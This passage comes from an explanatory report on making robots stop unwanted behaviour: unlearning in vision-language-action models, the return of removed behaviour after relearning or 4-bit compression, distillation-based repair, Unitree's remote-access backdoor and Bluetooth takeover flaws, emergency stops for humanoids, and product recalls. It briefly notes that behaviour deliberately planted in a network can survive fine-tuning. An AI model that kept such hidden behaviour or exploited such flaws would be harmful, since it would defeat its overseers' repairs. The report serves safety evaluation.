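Even VLA-Forget left violations in one run out of 20. The table has no row for the unedited model, so readers cannot tell how many violations the edit prevented. Other results in the paper do compare the edited model with the original. Accuracy at reproducing the forgotten actions fell by 88 percentage points, but accuracy on the actions the model was supposed to keep also fell, by 21 points.

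Raising the learning rate, which makes each training step larger, reduced violations but also made the model less successful at its tasks. At a rate of 0.000005, the model succeeded at 80 per cent of tasks and committed violations in 11 per cent of runs. A rate a hundred times higher reduced violations to 3 per cent and task success to 62 per cent.

Storing the models at lower precision weakened forgetting for every method. At 4 bits, VLA-Forget's forgetting score fell by 5 points and its violation rate rose from 5 to 8 per cent, while the violation rate after gradient ascent more than tripled. SalUn's violation rate fell slightly even though its forgetting score dropped by 11 points, so small differences between the methods deserve little weight.

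It is also unclear how the researchers scored task success on Open X-Embodiment, which consists of recordings that cannot react to a robot's new movements. They describe the results as averages over five random seeds but list only one in their settings. They leave tests on real robots to future work. They write that the method "should not be interpreted as providing certified erasure", and that further analysis is needed to show whether it removes the underlying knowledge or mainly suppresses the behaviour.

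### Finding the pattern behind an empty grasp

A robot arm sometimes closes its gripper on empty air, then continues as if it had grasped the object, moving across the table and opening the gripper at the destination. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls this "state hallucination". Its method, SOUL, searches for the internal activity that accompanies the error and trains the network to produce less of that activity.

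The numbers inside a layer are hard to interpret because each one usually contributes to many behaviours. SOUL uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the layer's activity as a combination of patterns called features. The autoencoder has 4,096 features and uses at most 100 at a time.

The researchers then sort recorded runs into clean successes, failures with the empty-grasp error and other failures. They measure how strongly each feature responds in each region of the image, such as the gripper or the target object, and take its peak in every run. The basic score for a feature is:

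average peak in failures with the error − ½ × (average peak in clean successes + average peak in other failures)

If the three averages were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3, the score would be 0.8 − (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6. Including the other failures helps exclude features that respond to any failure. SOUL adds terms that favour features specific to the error and penalise those active in successes. It selects five combinations of feature and region to suppress, and five associated with clean success to strengthen.

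Training reduces the activity of the unwanted features on recordings of the error and increases the activity of the useful ones on recordings of success. As in VLA-Forget, the changes go into adapters while the original weights stay frozen. The autoencoder also stays fixed and is used only to measure the features. Lower activity in the unwanted features would be weak evidence by itself that the error is gone, because training could shift the same error into activity that the chosen features don't capture. A better test is whether the robot makes the error less often.

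In simulation, the unlearning method cut the share of OpenVLA's runs with the error from 70 to 44 per cent on a set of tasks called LIBERO-Plus, and raised overall task success from 26 to 58 per cent. In simulated kitchens with π0.5, another vision-language-action model, the error fell from 40 to 22.9 per cent and success rose from 41.9 to 54.3 per cent. Gradient ascent made the error more common in both settings and reduced success to zero with OpenVLA and 4.8 per cent with π0.5.

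The researchers carried out 50 runs on a physical Franka arm, across both models and under varied visual conditions. Clean successes rose by an average of 20 percentage points, and failures with the error fell by 22. These results are encouraging, but 50 runs across two models are too few to estimate the improvement precisely.

SOUL preserved 89 per cent of the outcomes that had been right before the edit. Chance may explain some of the new failures, since the unedited robot might also have failed on a second attempt. The error SOUL was meant to remove remained common, especially in LIBERO-Plus, so SOUL is better described as making a recurring mistake rarer than as removing it. Its developers did not test whether the mistake returned after further training.

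### Comparing edits with retraining on a real arm

The natural standard for unlearning is a network retrained without the offending examples. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on a physical robot arm in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*. They recorded 130 demonstrations of moving a cup to a target, including 30 in which the operator released the cup in the wrong place and it toppled.

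The researchers trained two networks on all 130 demonstrations: a small one called ACT, and π0.5, which has three billion weights. They then tried three edits. Gradient ascent increased the network's error on the 30 bad demonstrations. Fine-tuning trained the network further on the 100 good ones. The "redirect" edit identified the moments when the bad demonstrations departed from the good ones and trained the network towards the correct movement at those moments. Each version of the robot made 20 attempts with the same sequence of cup positions, and people scored the videos without knowing which version they were watching.

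| Version of the robot | ACT successes, out of 20 | π0.5 successes, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 5 | 2 |
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 8 |
| Fine-tuning on good demonstrations | 9 | 18 |
| Redirect | 18 | 17 |
| Retrained without the bad demonstrations | 20 | 19 |

Redirecting did much better than gradient ascent with both networks, probably because it gave the robot a movement to replace the bad one. *Behavior Uncloning* (2026) reports similar results with a related method, which raised the success rate by an average of 44 percentage points in simulated and real tasks and nearly matched retraining on filtered data.

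Li and colleagues also checked whether the edited networks retained traces of the 30 demonstrations. They measured whether a network predicted those demonstrations better than similar ones it had never trained on. A score of 0.5 means no difference, and 1 means the network predicted every removed demonstration better than every new one. Retrained ACT networks scored 0.639 on average. The redirected network scored 1.000, the same as the unedited one.

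That trace does not prove that the robot still tends to topple the cup. The redirect edit changed only the moments where the bad movement branched off, about 9 per cent of the frames, and the network retained the rest of each demonstration. At the edited moments, the trace of the bad demonstrations had fallen to the level of a retrained network. What remains may be harmless if the goal is to stop cups falling, but it is a failure if the goal is to delete someone's recordings.

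Other measurements are more worrying for safety. Redirection closed only a quarter of the gap between the ACT network's movements and those of a retrained network. The researchers also report that the repair holds only in situations like those in the training data, and that the old tendency can survive if the robot has already gone far off course. None of the redirected robots knocked the cup over in the old way during their 20 attempts, but 20 attempts are too few to rule out a true rate as high as about 14 per cent. The unedited π0.5 robot succeeded only at two particular cup positions, so a short test at similar positions could have missed the fault.

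### Forgotten material that comes back

Researchers have studied the return of unlearned material much more thoroughly in language models than in robots. Their results are relevant because OpenVLA and π0.5 both contain a language model, and robot researchers have borrowed methods such as gradient ascent and NPO. The usual test, called relearning, is to train the edited model briefly on some of the material it was meant to forget. If the model relearns much faster than one that never encountered the material, the edit did not remove the material completely.

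*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) removed a tenth of a dataset from several models, then trained them again on a tenth of the removed data. A model that had never trained on the removed data still reproduced little of it. The edited models recovered it to differing degrees, though one version of NPO stayed close to the model that had never trained on it. A newer method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted relearning better than gradient ascent and NPO, but not as well as retraining.

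*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found on several models that the unlearning methods that produced the best behaviour before relearning lost the most of that improvement afterwards. The paper also shows that a relearning test can overstate how much forgotten knowledge returns. Gradient ascent had damaged one model so badly that it answered only 26 per cent of general questions correctly. Relearning raised that figure to 55 per cent, so much of the apparent return of forgotten knowledge was a recovery of the model's general ability.

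*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that edited models tend to recover forgotten material after fine-tuning on separate, harmless data. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), however, a small number of related examples fully restored the forgotten knowledge, while unrelated examples did not. If robots behave similarly, the risk is greatest when a routine update teaches a movement similar to the one the maker removed. Behaviour deliberately planted in a network can also survive later fine-tuning.

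### Rounding the repair away

Makers often store a network's weights with fewer bits so that it fits on a smaller computer. This process, called quantization, rounds each weight to the nearest of a limited number of levels. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that, without further training, quantization could restore knowledge that a language model had apparently forgotten.

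*QUAIL* (2026) explains the mechanism. The gap between neighbouring levels is:

gap = (largest weight − smallest weight) ÷ 2^(number of bits)

Suppose the weights run from −1 to 1 and unlearning raises one of them from 0.26 to 0.29. At 4 bits, the gap between rounding levels is 0.125, so both values round to 0.25 and the edit disappears. At 8 bits, the gap is about 0.008, and the values stay different. If enough weights round to their old levels, the compressed network is nearly the same as it was before unlearning.

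Small changes to the weights are less likely to damage other skills but more likely to be lost when the model is compressed. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* proposes larger changes to selected weights. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) improves on the early methods. After compression to 4 bits, its model was no more likely to recite forgotten books, but its recitation score on a set of news articles rose from about 1 to 6.

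### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model that behaves perfectly after unlearning can still retain what it learned. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English only. To try to remove the Korean, they adjusted the bilingual model until its outputs matched those of the English-only model almost exactly in both languages. When they then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

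The two models behaved almost identically, like the delivery robots whose engineers had deleted or only overridden a short cut, but their weights differed. When the researchers trained a new model from random starting weights to copy the same English-only outputs, it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

The new model started with no knowledge of Korean and gained none from the outputs it copied. This suggests that engineers can strengthen ordinary unlearning by suppressing the behaviour in the original model and then training a new model to copy its outputs, which is called distillation. In tests with Korean and with multiplication and division, the copies resisted relearning much better than the models they copied, and in some cases nearly as well as models trained on filtered data.

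Training a whole new network is expensive, so the researchers also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the edited model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × edited weights + α × β × random noise

When α is 0, the network doesn't change. As α approaches 1, less of the old network remains, so the result resists relearning better but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a network as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. Engineers had to label only 0.01 per cent of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

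| Approach | Cost | Resistance to return | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Forget | 60 training steps on one processor | Forgetting fell from 93 to 88 at 4 bits; relearning untested | Recorded and synthetic robot data |
| UNDO | 60 to 80 per cent of retraining at its strongest setting | Similar to retraining at that setting | Small language models |
| Unlearning, then copying into a fresh network | Training a complete new network | Close to retraining in the best cases | Small language models |
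| Retraining without the offending data | Full training, plus checking all the data | The standard for the other methods | Language models and a robot arm |

UNDO worked less well on a more realistic task, removing hazardous biological and computer-security knowledge from a model with about two billion weights. It slowed relearning, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by an average of 4.88 per cent, and other methods achieved a similar balance between slowing relearning and preserving general knowledge. The researchers suspect they did not train the copy for long enough.

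Another weakness of distillation for robots is that the copy can lose only behaviour the original no longer shows. The OpenVLA model edited by SOUL still made the empty-grasp error in 44 per cent of simulated runs, so a new network distilled from it would probably learn to make the error too. In the arithmetic experiments, distillation also worked less well when the earlier unlearning was incomplete. In a robot, each small copying error also changes what the camera records next, so errors can build up over a movement.

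Retraining avoids these problems only if engineers can find the bad demonstrations. In simulation, Li and colleagues tested a method that ranks demonstrations by how suspect they are. The top 60 were all bad when the researchers had created the bad demonstrations themselves, but only 43 per cent were bad when the bad demonstrations came from naturally less skilled operators. When they retrained π0.5, Li and colleagues repeated only the training on their own demonstrations and kept the pretrained network underneath, so retraining of this kind would not remove a fault in that network.

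### How much of this applies to robots

The experiments on physical arms show that an edit can make an unwanted movement much rarer while preserving most other skills, and that an edited network can differ from a retrained one even when the two succeed about equally often. In VLA-Forget's tests on robot data, compression weakened the forgetting. But nobody has yet published evidence of a deliberately removed behaviour returning in a physical robot after compression or a routine update, so that risk is inferred from language models.

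The closest evidence on relearning in robots comes from simulation. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trained robot networks on a series of tasks, and learning new tasks made them worse at earlier ones. The researchers then retrained them on an earlier task. Pi0, a large pretrained model, regained its best performance in 6.2 to 10.5 per cent of the original number of training steps, depending on the set of tasks. A smaller network without pretraining needed 33 to 187 per cent.

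Pi0 had evidently kept much of the skill it no longer displayed. But it had lost that skill by accident, and a method designed to remove it might have done so more thoroughly. The researchers also retrained it on the full set of original demonstrations, which a maker trying to keep a dangerous behaviour out would have no reason to do. Simulated tests may also overstate how much a model retains. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) warns that the standard tasks often appear in the models' pretraining data.

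Unlearning could last better or worse in robots than in language models. A dangerous movement may need precise timing and positions, which are easier to disrupt than a memorised fact. But it may also share most of its components with useful movements. Reaching towards a person's hand is almost the same action as reaching towards a cup beside it, so a network that can still reach for the cup has most of what it needs to reach for the hand.

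### What a convincing test would measure

A maker that claims to have removed a behaviour from a deployed robot should test the original version, the edited version and, if it can afford one, a version retrained without the data that taught the behaviour. The maker needs the original to confirm that the test can provoke the behaviour. The retrained version shows how often similar accidents happen in a robot that never learned the behaviour.

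The test must use the software exactly as the robot will run it, including any compression. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) points out that identical weights can produce different movements if the settings that convert the network's outputs into motor commands change. A laboratory test of the full-precision network would miss the most obvious way for the removed behaviour to return if the robots in people's homes run a 4-bit version.

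Next, engineers have to put the robot in the dangerous situation many times, with a dummy in place of a person. VLA-Forget left a violation rate of 5 per cent. By the 3/*n* rule, engineers would need about 60 attempts in which the robot never reaches for the hand to rule out a rate that high. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* tested many of its edits in only 18 simulated runs each. Engineers should vary the lighting, the objects, the wording of the instruction and the starting position, and should begin some attempts with the arm already partway through the bad movement.

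Engineers also need to test every other skill from start to finish after removing one. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) examined a method that removes a skill by subtracting the weight changes associated with it. An edit that looks harmless in a single prediction can still ruin another skill over a whole movement, especially when the skills share basic motions.

To test whether the behaviour returns, engineers would train a copy of the edited network on a few of the offending examples and count the steps until the behaviour reappears. They would do the same with the retrained network. If the edited copy took 600 steps and the retrained one 6,000, most of the behaviour was still in the edited network's weights. Engineers should also track ordinary skills, because a general recovery could be mistaken for the return of one behaviour. They should put a separate copy through the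 maker's next planned update, since that is the kind of training the robots will receive.

Li and colleagues have published a plan for a stricter comparison of edited and retrained robots. They would test the versions in random order within each session, set the acceptable difference in advance and use two scorers who don't know which version they are watching. Their completed trials tested one version after another, so a gradual change in the equipment could have affected the results.

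Even after a good result, a maker would want a staged release and a way to roll back. Rolling back would restore the behaviour that the edit was supposed to remove, so the maker would also need to add an operating restriction or a safety filter, or keep the robots switched off until it had a better repair.

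## Unitree: built-in remote access and faults in robots already sold

Even a well-tested repair helps only the robots that receive it. Unitree, a company in Hangzhou, China, sells robot dogs and humanoids to universities, police forces and other customers in many countries. Unlike Waymo, which can park its taxis, Unitree cannot take a robot out of service after selling it or make the owner install an update. Unitree (2026) reported shipping more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025. That year, security researchers showed that an older Unitree robot dog had an undocumented remote-access service and that four later models shared a wireless security flaw.

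### A hidden service in the Go1

The Go1, a robot dog that Unitree released in 2021, sold from about $2,700. Its original software launched CloudSail, another company's remote-access service, each time the robot started up, which makes the launch base behaviour. Unitree did not mention the service in its documentation or give owners a chance to accept or refuse it. Anyone with a valid key to the service could take complete control of a Go1 that was online, according to *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a notice from AHA!, a group of security researchers in Austin, Texas.

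Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found the service while tinkering with their own Go1s. Outsiders could see where the robots were and watch live video from any that were online, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). Robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon may have been vulnerable at some point.

Unitree received an unconfirmed warning on Twitter in December 2023. Makris and Finisterre published their findings on 21 March 2025 and e-mailed the company the next day. Unitree changed the key on 24 March and shut the service down on 29 March, according to its statement in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*. The shutdown came eight days after the findings were published and about 15 months after the first warning.

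Unitree accepted that the Go1 had a vulnerability but denied that it was a backdoor, which in its view requires concealment and intent. It said that the service was meant to let users operate the robot remotely, that anyone who logged in to the robot could see the files, and that hackers had illegally obtained a key that the cloud provider was responsible for. The argument about concealment is weak, because few buyers of a robot dog search its files for services that the manual leaves out. Makris told Axios that he could not tell whether Unitree had intended to create a backdoor or had just programmed carelessly, but the repair is the same in either case.

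Shutting down the service protected every Go1 at once, including those whose owners did not know about the problem, but left the CloudSail program on the robots. AHA! warned that the weakness would return if the maker issued another valid key, and advised owners to disable the program. If an owner has not done so, remote access remains on the robot as dormant residual behaviour.

The Go1 also has a widely known default login, which is harder to remove. Some of the robot's own scripts depend on it, so changing it may stop the robot from working properly, according to heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover*.

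### A wireless flaw in four later models

Unitree said its later robots had never used CloudSail. But on 20 September 2025 Makris and Finisterre disclosed a different flaw, in the function that connects the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids to Wi-Fi. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of a robot, which could then hack other Unitree robots nearby. IEEE Spectrum knew of no earlier major public exploit of a commercial humanoid (*Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, 2025).

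Makris warned that an intruder could secretly stop a robot from installing new firmware. A later update would then repair only the robots that had not already been compromised.

The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025. In July the company indicated that a fix might take years, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), and then it stopped replying. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. An outside check on 7 October found that recent updates had not corrected the flaw, but this was only eight days after the announcement, so the promised fixes may not have been released yet.

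In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed two more flaws in the G1 EDU, one of which he could exploit over Bluetooth. Both affect firmware up to version 1.5.2, according to VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*. The newest G1 firmware in AHA!'s 2025 tests was 1.4.4. The Bluetooth attack again involved the Wi-Fi set-up function, but Laflamme had to bypass a protection that the 2025 attack had not faced. Unitree had apparently strengthened the function since 2025, but it was still not secure.

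Unitree handled this report much better. According to Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026), it fixed the cloud-service part of the problem within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000, and he called the collaboration close to ideal. The faults in the robot's firmware take longer to fix. At the end of August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported that no accessible guidance from Unitree identified a fixed version. A search found no later confirmation of a fix, and no recall of any Unitree model over these flaws.

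### What an owner can remove

An owner who distrusts a cloud service can keep the robot offline or connect it only to an isolated network, which also stops it from sending data to the maker. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that a G1 sent sensor and status data to remote servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. Unitree says that its robots are offline by default and that connected ones send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025).

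Keeping a robot offline does not protect it from the Bluetooth flaws, which attackers can exploit without the internet. It also stops the robot from downloading a repair, so a G1 that has never been online may still have the flaws. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot-security company Alias Robotics, therefore advises owners to disable Bluetooth as well. But he told IEEE Spectrum that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real", which few owners can do.

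How much an expert owner can change a robot's firmware depends on whether the robot checks who made that firmware. Boston Dynamics' robot dog, Spot, uses cryptographic signatures to detect altered firmware, according to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026). If only the maker can produce a valid signature, an owner cannot remove a built-in function unless the maker supplies firmware without it.

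Unitree's robots cannot distinguish the company's updates from altered ones, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), which suggests that the weakness affects all of Unitree's current products. A skilled owner could use it to remove an unwanted service, but an attacker with access to the robot could also use it to add one that survives later updates. AHA! knew of no public method for making such an attack without the owner's knowledge.

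Signatures would make such tampering much harder, but they would also stop owners from making their own repairs. That is a serious loss when the maker has discontinued a model, as Unitree has with the Go1. A maker could avoid this by letting owners register their own signing key, so that the robot accepts changes only from the maker or the owner.

| Situation | What Unitree can do | What the owner can do | What may remain |
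|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in a cloud service | Correct it or switch it off for every robot | Keep the robot offline | The robot's own program for connecting to the service |
| Fault in the firmware | Release an update | Install it | The fault, in every robot that misses the update |
| Robot that never goes online | Tell the owner, if it knows who that is | Disable Bluetooth or stop using the robot | All the original software |

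### A kick, a collapsed crane and falls in public

Unitree's robots have also behaved dangerously without any sign of hacking. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news reports of such incidents, but its summaries are AI-generated, so they are weak evidence about causes.

- In July 2025 a Unitree H1 thrashed about while hanging from a crane in a laboratory. The crane collapsed and the robot narrowly missed technicians, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing*.
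- In December 2025 a Unitree G1 that was copying a man's movements kicked him, as OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* describes.
- In early 2026 a humanoid hit and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu, and a robot made by XPeng, another Chinese company, fell on stage in Shenzhen. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* does not name the maker of the Chengdu robot.
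- In August 2026 several humanoids lost control in Beijing during preparations for the World Humanoid Robot Games and the World Robot Conference. Some crashed into barriers and one broke at the waist, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events*, which names no makers.

Only the report on the kick gives a specific cause, and the news stories behind it give different ones. One attributes the kick to a delay between the man's movement and the robot's, and another to an error in measuring distance. In either case, the robot was repeating the man's own kick. It would need a separate check that blocks a movement when a person is within reach, because reducing the delay would not stop it from kicking somebody else who stood too close.

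The summary of the H1 incident gives no cause. The robot's balancing software may have been running while its feet were off the ground. Such software corrects the robot's posture by pushing against the floor, and it may keep applying more force if the correction has no effect. If this was the cause, the software could work normally on the ground, and the repair would be to stop it from running when the robot detects no contact at its feet.

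A search found no recall, software update or sales restriction after any of these incidents. The XPeng robot's fall is not evidence about Unitree's robots, and the Chengdu and Beijing incidents can't be used as evidence about them until the makers are identified.

### Why an emergency stop can cause a fall

When a factory robot does something dangerous, a worker can press a button that cuts its power. A robot arm fixed to the floor then stops moving, but a walking humanoid falls over. Laflamme put the G1's weight at about 90 pounds (41 kg). To stop safely, a humanoid has to keep its motors and balancing software running until it is standing still. Ordinary safety standards assume that a machine without power is safe, and *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch the fail-passive gap.

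Siemens researchers built a small work area around a G1 EDU. If a person crosses a light beam or presses the emergency button, a safety-certified controller sends the robot a wireless command to stop and stand. The robot also stands still if it loses the connection, and it starts again only after somebody resets the system.

Safety engineers rate such a system by adding up the rates at which its parts fail dangerously:

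total failure rate = detection + evaluation + reaction

In a comparable Siemens design for ordinary machines, detecting the emergency contributes about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours and deciding to stop contributes 5, which together make one dangerous failure in roughly 170 million hours. That design then cuts the power with a pair of switches, and engineers know how often such switches fail. The G1's reaction instead depends on software that keeps the robot upright. Nobody has established its failure rate, so the total for the G1 is unknown.

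Security flaws make the problem worse. The G1's onboard computers, which are not safety-rated, receive the stop command and keep the robot balanced. Laflamme's Bluetooth attack gave him full control of the computer that handles walking. An intruder with that control could presumably make the robot ignore the stop command. Cutting the power, if someone could do it, would then make the robot fall where it stood.

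### Deciding whether to stop or fall

A humanoid sometimes cannot stop without falling, for example in the middle of a fast run. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a way to learn the set of states from which a robot's emergency controller can reliably bring it to a stable position. Operators could then keep the robot within those states so the emergency button works whenever someone presses it.

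Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a G1 controller to stop from many different movements, along with two networks that estimate whether stopping is still possible. One estimates the probability of success. The other estimates a danger value, *V*, which has to be low before the robot tries to stop:

*V*(now) = max(*g*, min(*l*, *V*(next)))

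Here *g* is positive if the robot is too low or tilted too far, and *l* is positive while it is still moving. Suppose the robot is upright but moving, with *g* = −0.6 and *l* = 0.5. If it will be standing still a moment later, with a danger value of −0.4, its danger value now is also −0.4. If it will be falling, with a value of 0.8, its value now is 0.5. One calibration allowed a stop only if the value was −0.34 or lower and the estimated probability of success was at least 90 per cent. If either test fails, the robot switches to damping, and its joints resist movement as it goes down.

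In simulation, the stopping controller succeeded in 96.4 per cent of 179,650 attempts that began from recorded human movements. It did worse at higher speeds and could recover only up to around 2 to 3 metres per second. The two networks that screened each stop before it was attempted let through 3.89 per cent of the impossible ones, and 99.78 per cent of the stops they let through were possible.

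If those rates apply to the same attempts, the networks approved about 250 of the 6,391 stops that failed and about 113,000 of the 173,259 that succeeded. The robot would then have made a controlled fall in about a third of the cases in which it could have stayed standing. That caution is reasonable if a failed stop is much more dangerous than a controlled fall, but a controlled fall can still injure someone beside the robot. The researchers used simple damping as a stand-in for a controlled fall and left the design of a better one to others.

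### A standard for robots that balance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. ISO lists it as a committee draft, an early version that national standards bodies review. The German standards body, DIN, lists a European version, prEN ISO 25785-1, which began in January 2026. An IEEE study group has proposed ways to classify humanoids, measure their stability and test how they respond to a fall, according to The Robot Report. Standards are not binding by themselves, but meeting one can help a company comply with EU machinery law.

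The ISO draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not apply to a demonstration like the one in Chengdu or to a G1 in somebody's home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely, so it might not have covered the G1 that kicked the man it was copying. ISO refers makers of robots for non-industrial settings to other standards, such as ISO 13482.

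## Machines returned, replaced or destroyed

Unitree could correct at least some of its robots' faults with new software. If a battery can catch fire, the maker usually has to replace a part or take back the whole machine.

On 9 April 2026 Wybotics, a company in Tianjin, China, recalled about 5,000 robotic pool vacuums because their lithium-ion batteries can overheat. It had received ten reports of vacuums overheating or catching fire. Nine involved property damage, and nobody was hurt, according to *Wybotics Recalls Robotic Pool Vacuums Due to Burn and Fire Hazards* (2026) from the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US regulator for most household products.

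Software can lower the risk from a weak battery, for instance by ending the charge early, but it cannot repair the battery. Some of the Wybotics vacuums overheated when they were not charging, and a damaged lithium cell can heat up without any command from the software. Wybotics did not offer a software patch.

Wybotics told owners to stop using the vacuums immediately and send them back with a free return label. Wybotics would ship a different model, the C2, within 15 days of receiving an old vacuum. Owners did not have to destroy anything. The notice has no information about what Wybotics does with the returned machines.

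Some dangerous faults can be fixed without returning the machine. Vanderhall, a US vehicle maker, recalled about 210 electric off-road vehicles that could keep their speed or accelerate after the driver released the pedal. In its notice, the CPSC told owners to stop driving until they had installed new firmware through a phone app. Owners could keep their vehicles because the fault was in software.

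### One hazard, two remedies

The Onewheel is an electric skateboard with a single wheel in the middle. The rider steers it and controls its speed, so it is not autonomous, but the rider depends on its software and motor for balance. Its maker, the Californian company Future Motion, has used three remedies for faults: a new part, new firmware and disposal.

In August 2022 Future Motion recalled about 20,500 footpads from one model of electric skateboard, the Onewheel GT. CPSC's *Future Motion Recalls Footpads for Onewheel GT Electric Skateboards* (2022) explains that a footpad could fail to disengage after the rider had jumped off, so the board might keep moving and hit a bystander. Owners needed only a new footpad.

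Three months later, CPSC (2022) urged owners to stop using all Onewheel models because the boards could throw their riders. Future Motion had refused to agree to a recall that the regulator found acceptable. The company argued that the boards were safe for people who followed basic riding principles, and that all board sports carry some risk.

In September 2023 the company agreed to recall all 300,000 boards. They could stop balancing the rider when pushed beyond their limits, according to CPSC's *Future Motion Recalls Onewheel Self-Balancing Electric Skateboards Due to Crash Hazard* (2023). Four people had died of head injuries between 2019 and 2021, at least three of them without helmets. This partly supports Future Motion's argument about careful riding, although a helmet does not prevent the fall itself.

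Owners of the four newer models could install firmware that makes the board buzz and vibrate when it nears its limits, runs low on battery or detects an error. Owners of the two oldest models, the original Onewheel and the Onewheel+, could get a partial refund as store credit after confirming they had disposed of the board.

The firmware warns the rider, but the notice does not mention any change to what the board does beyond its limits, so the loss of balance seems to remain in the newer boards. As with Tesla's Autopilot recall, the remedy relies on a person reacting in time.

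Future Motion apparently offered credit for the oldest boards because they could not take the update. AP's *All Onewheel Electric Skateboards Recalled* also reports this limit. The notice does not describe these boards as more dangerous than the others. The credit was pro-rated, so it was probably small for a board up to nine years old. It was also useful only to owners who wanted another Future Motion product, so some may well have kept riding their old boards.

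### Reasons to destroy a machine, and reasons not to

None of the recalls of Waymo's taxis, Cruise's taxis or Wybotics' pool vacuums required anyone to destroy a machine. Recalls of other autonomous robots may have, but the closest example here is the Onewheel recall, in which owners had to dispose of the board to get the credit.

The best reason to destroy a dangerous machine is to keep it from reaching a new owner. In 2022 the CPSC asked people not to resell or donate their Onewheels. US law forbids the sale of a recalled consumer product, but someone selling an old board online may not know about the recall, and the buyer may never hear of it.

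Disposal also spares the maker the cost of shipping and storing thousands of old machines, some with batteries that could catch fire on the way. It also prevents an owner from taking the credit and continuing to ride, provided the maker checks. The Onewheel notice does not specify what counts as confirmation of disposal. A photograph of a board cut in half would be fairly good evidence, and far stronger than a ticked box on a form.

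Destroying a machine also destroys evidence of what went wrong. Wybotics can examine returned vacuums to find out whether the battery faults came from one bad batch and whether its other models are at risk. Destruction is also wasteful when only the software is at fault, and GM reused some of Cruise's withdrawn cars to develop driver assistance. A maker could reasonably take back a sample for its engineers to examine and have owners recycle the rest, as long as they keep lithium batteries out of the household rubbish.

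### How many machines get the remedy

US law does not oblige private owners to have a recalled car repaired. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) found that owners had obtained the remedy for 62.1 per cent of the vehicles that major makers recalled between 2018 and 2022 by the fifth quarter of a recall. The rate was 84.1 per cent when the oldest vehicle in the recall was three years old or less. Completion reached about 80 per cent when the remedy was available within 60 days, but about 50 per cent when it took more than a year.

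Wireless updates do much better. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) covers Teslas whose software might not detect an open bonnet. For comparison, its *Recall Quarterly Report 23V130* (2026) covers Teslas with badly secured rear seats, and its *Recall Quarterly Report 23V743* (2026) covers some with the wrong air bag. The table gives the results of these recalls and the Autopilot recall after eight quarters.

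| Tesla recall | Type of fault | Vehicles recalled | Share remedied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open bonnet | Software | 1,849,638 | 99.3% |
| Autopilot controls | Software | 2,031,220 | 98.8% |
| Wrong air bag | Hardware | 194 | 75.8% |
| Rear seat frame | Hardware | 3,470 | 74.3% |

NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* warns against comparing recalls, because parts shortages and other delays affect some more than others. Comparing recalls by one maker over the same number of quarters removes some of these differences, and the gap between software and hardware recalls is large enough to be convincing. Most of the gap probably exists because owners have to arrange repairs for hardware faults. Even a software recall with a 99.3 per cent completion rate left about 13,000 cars with the old software.

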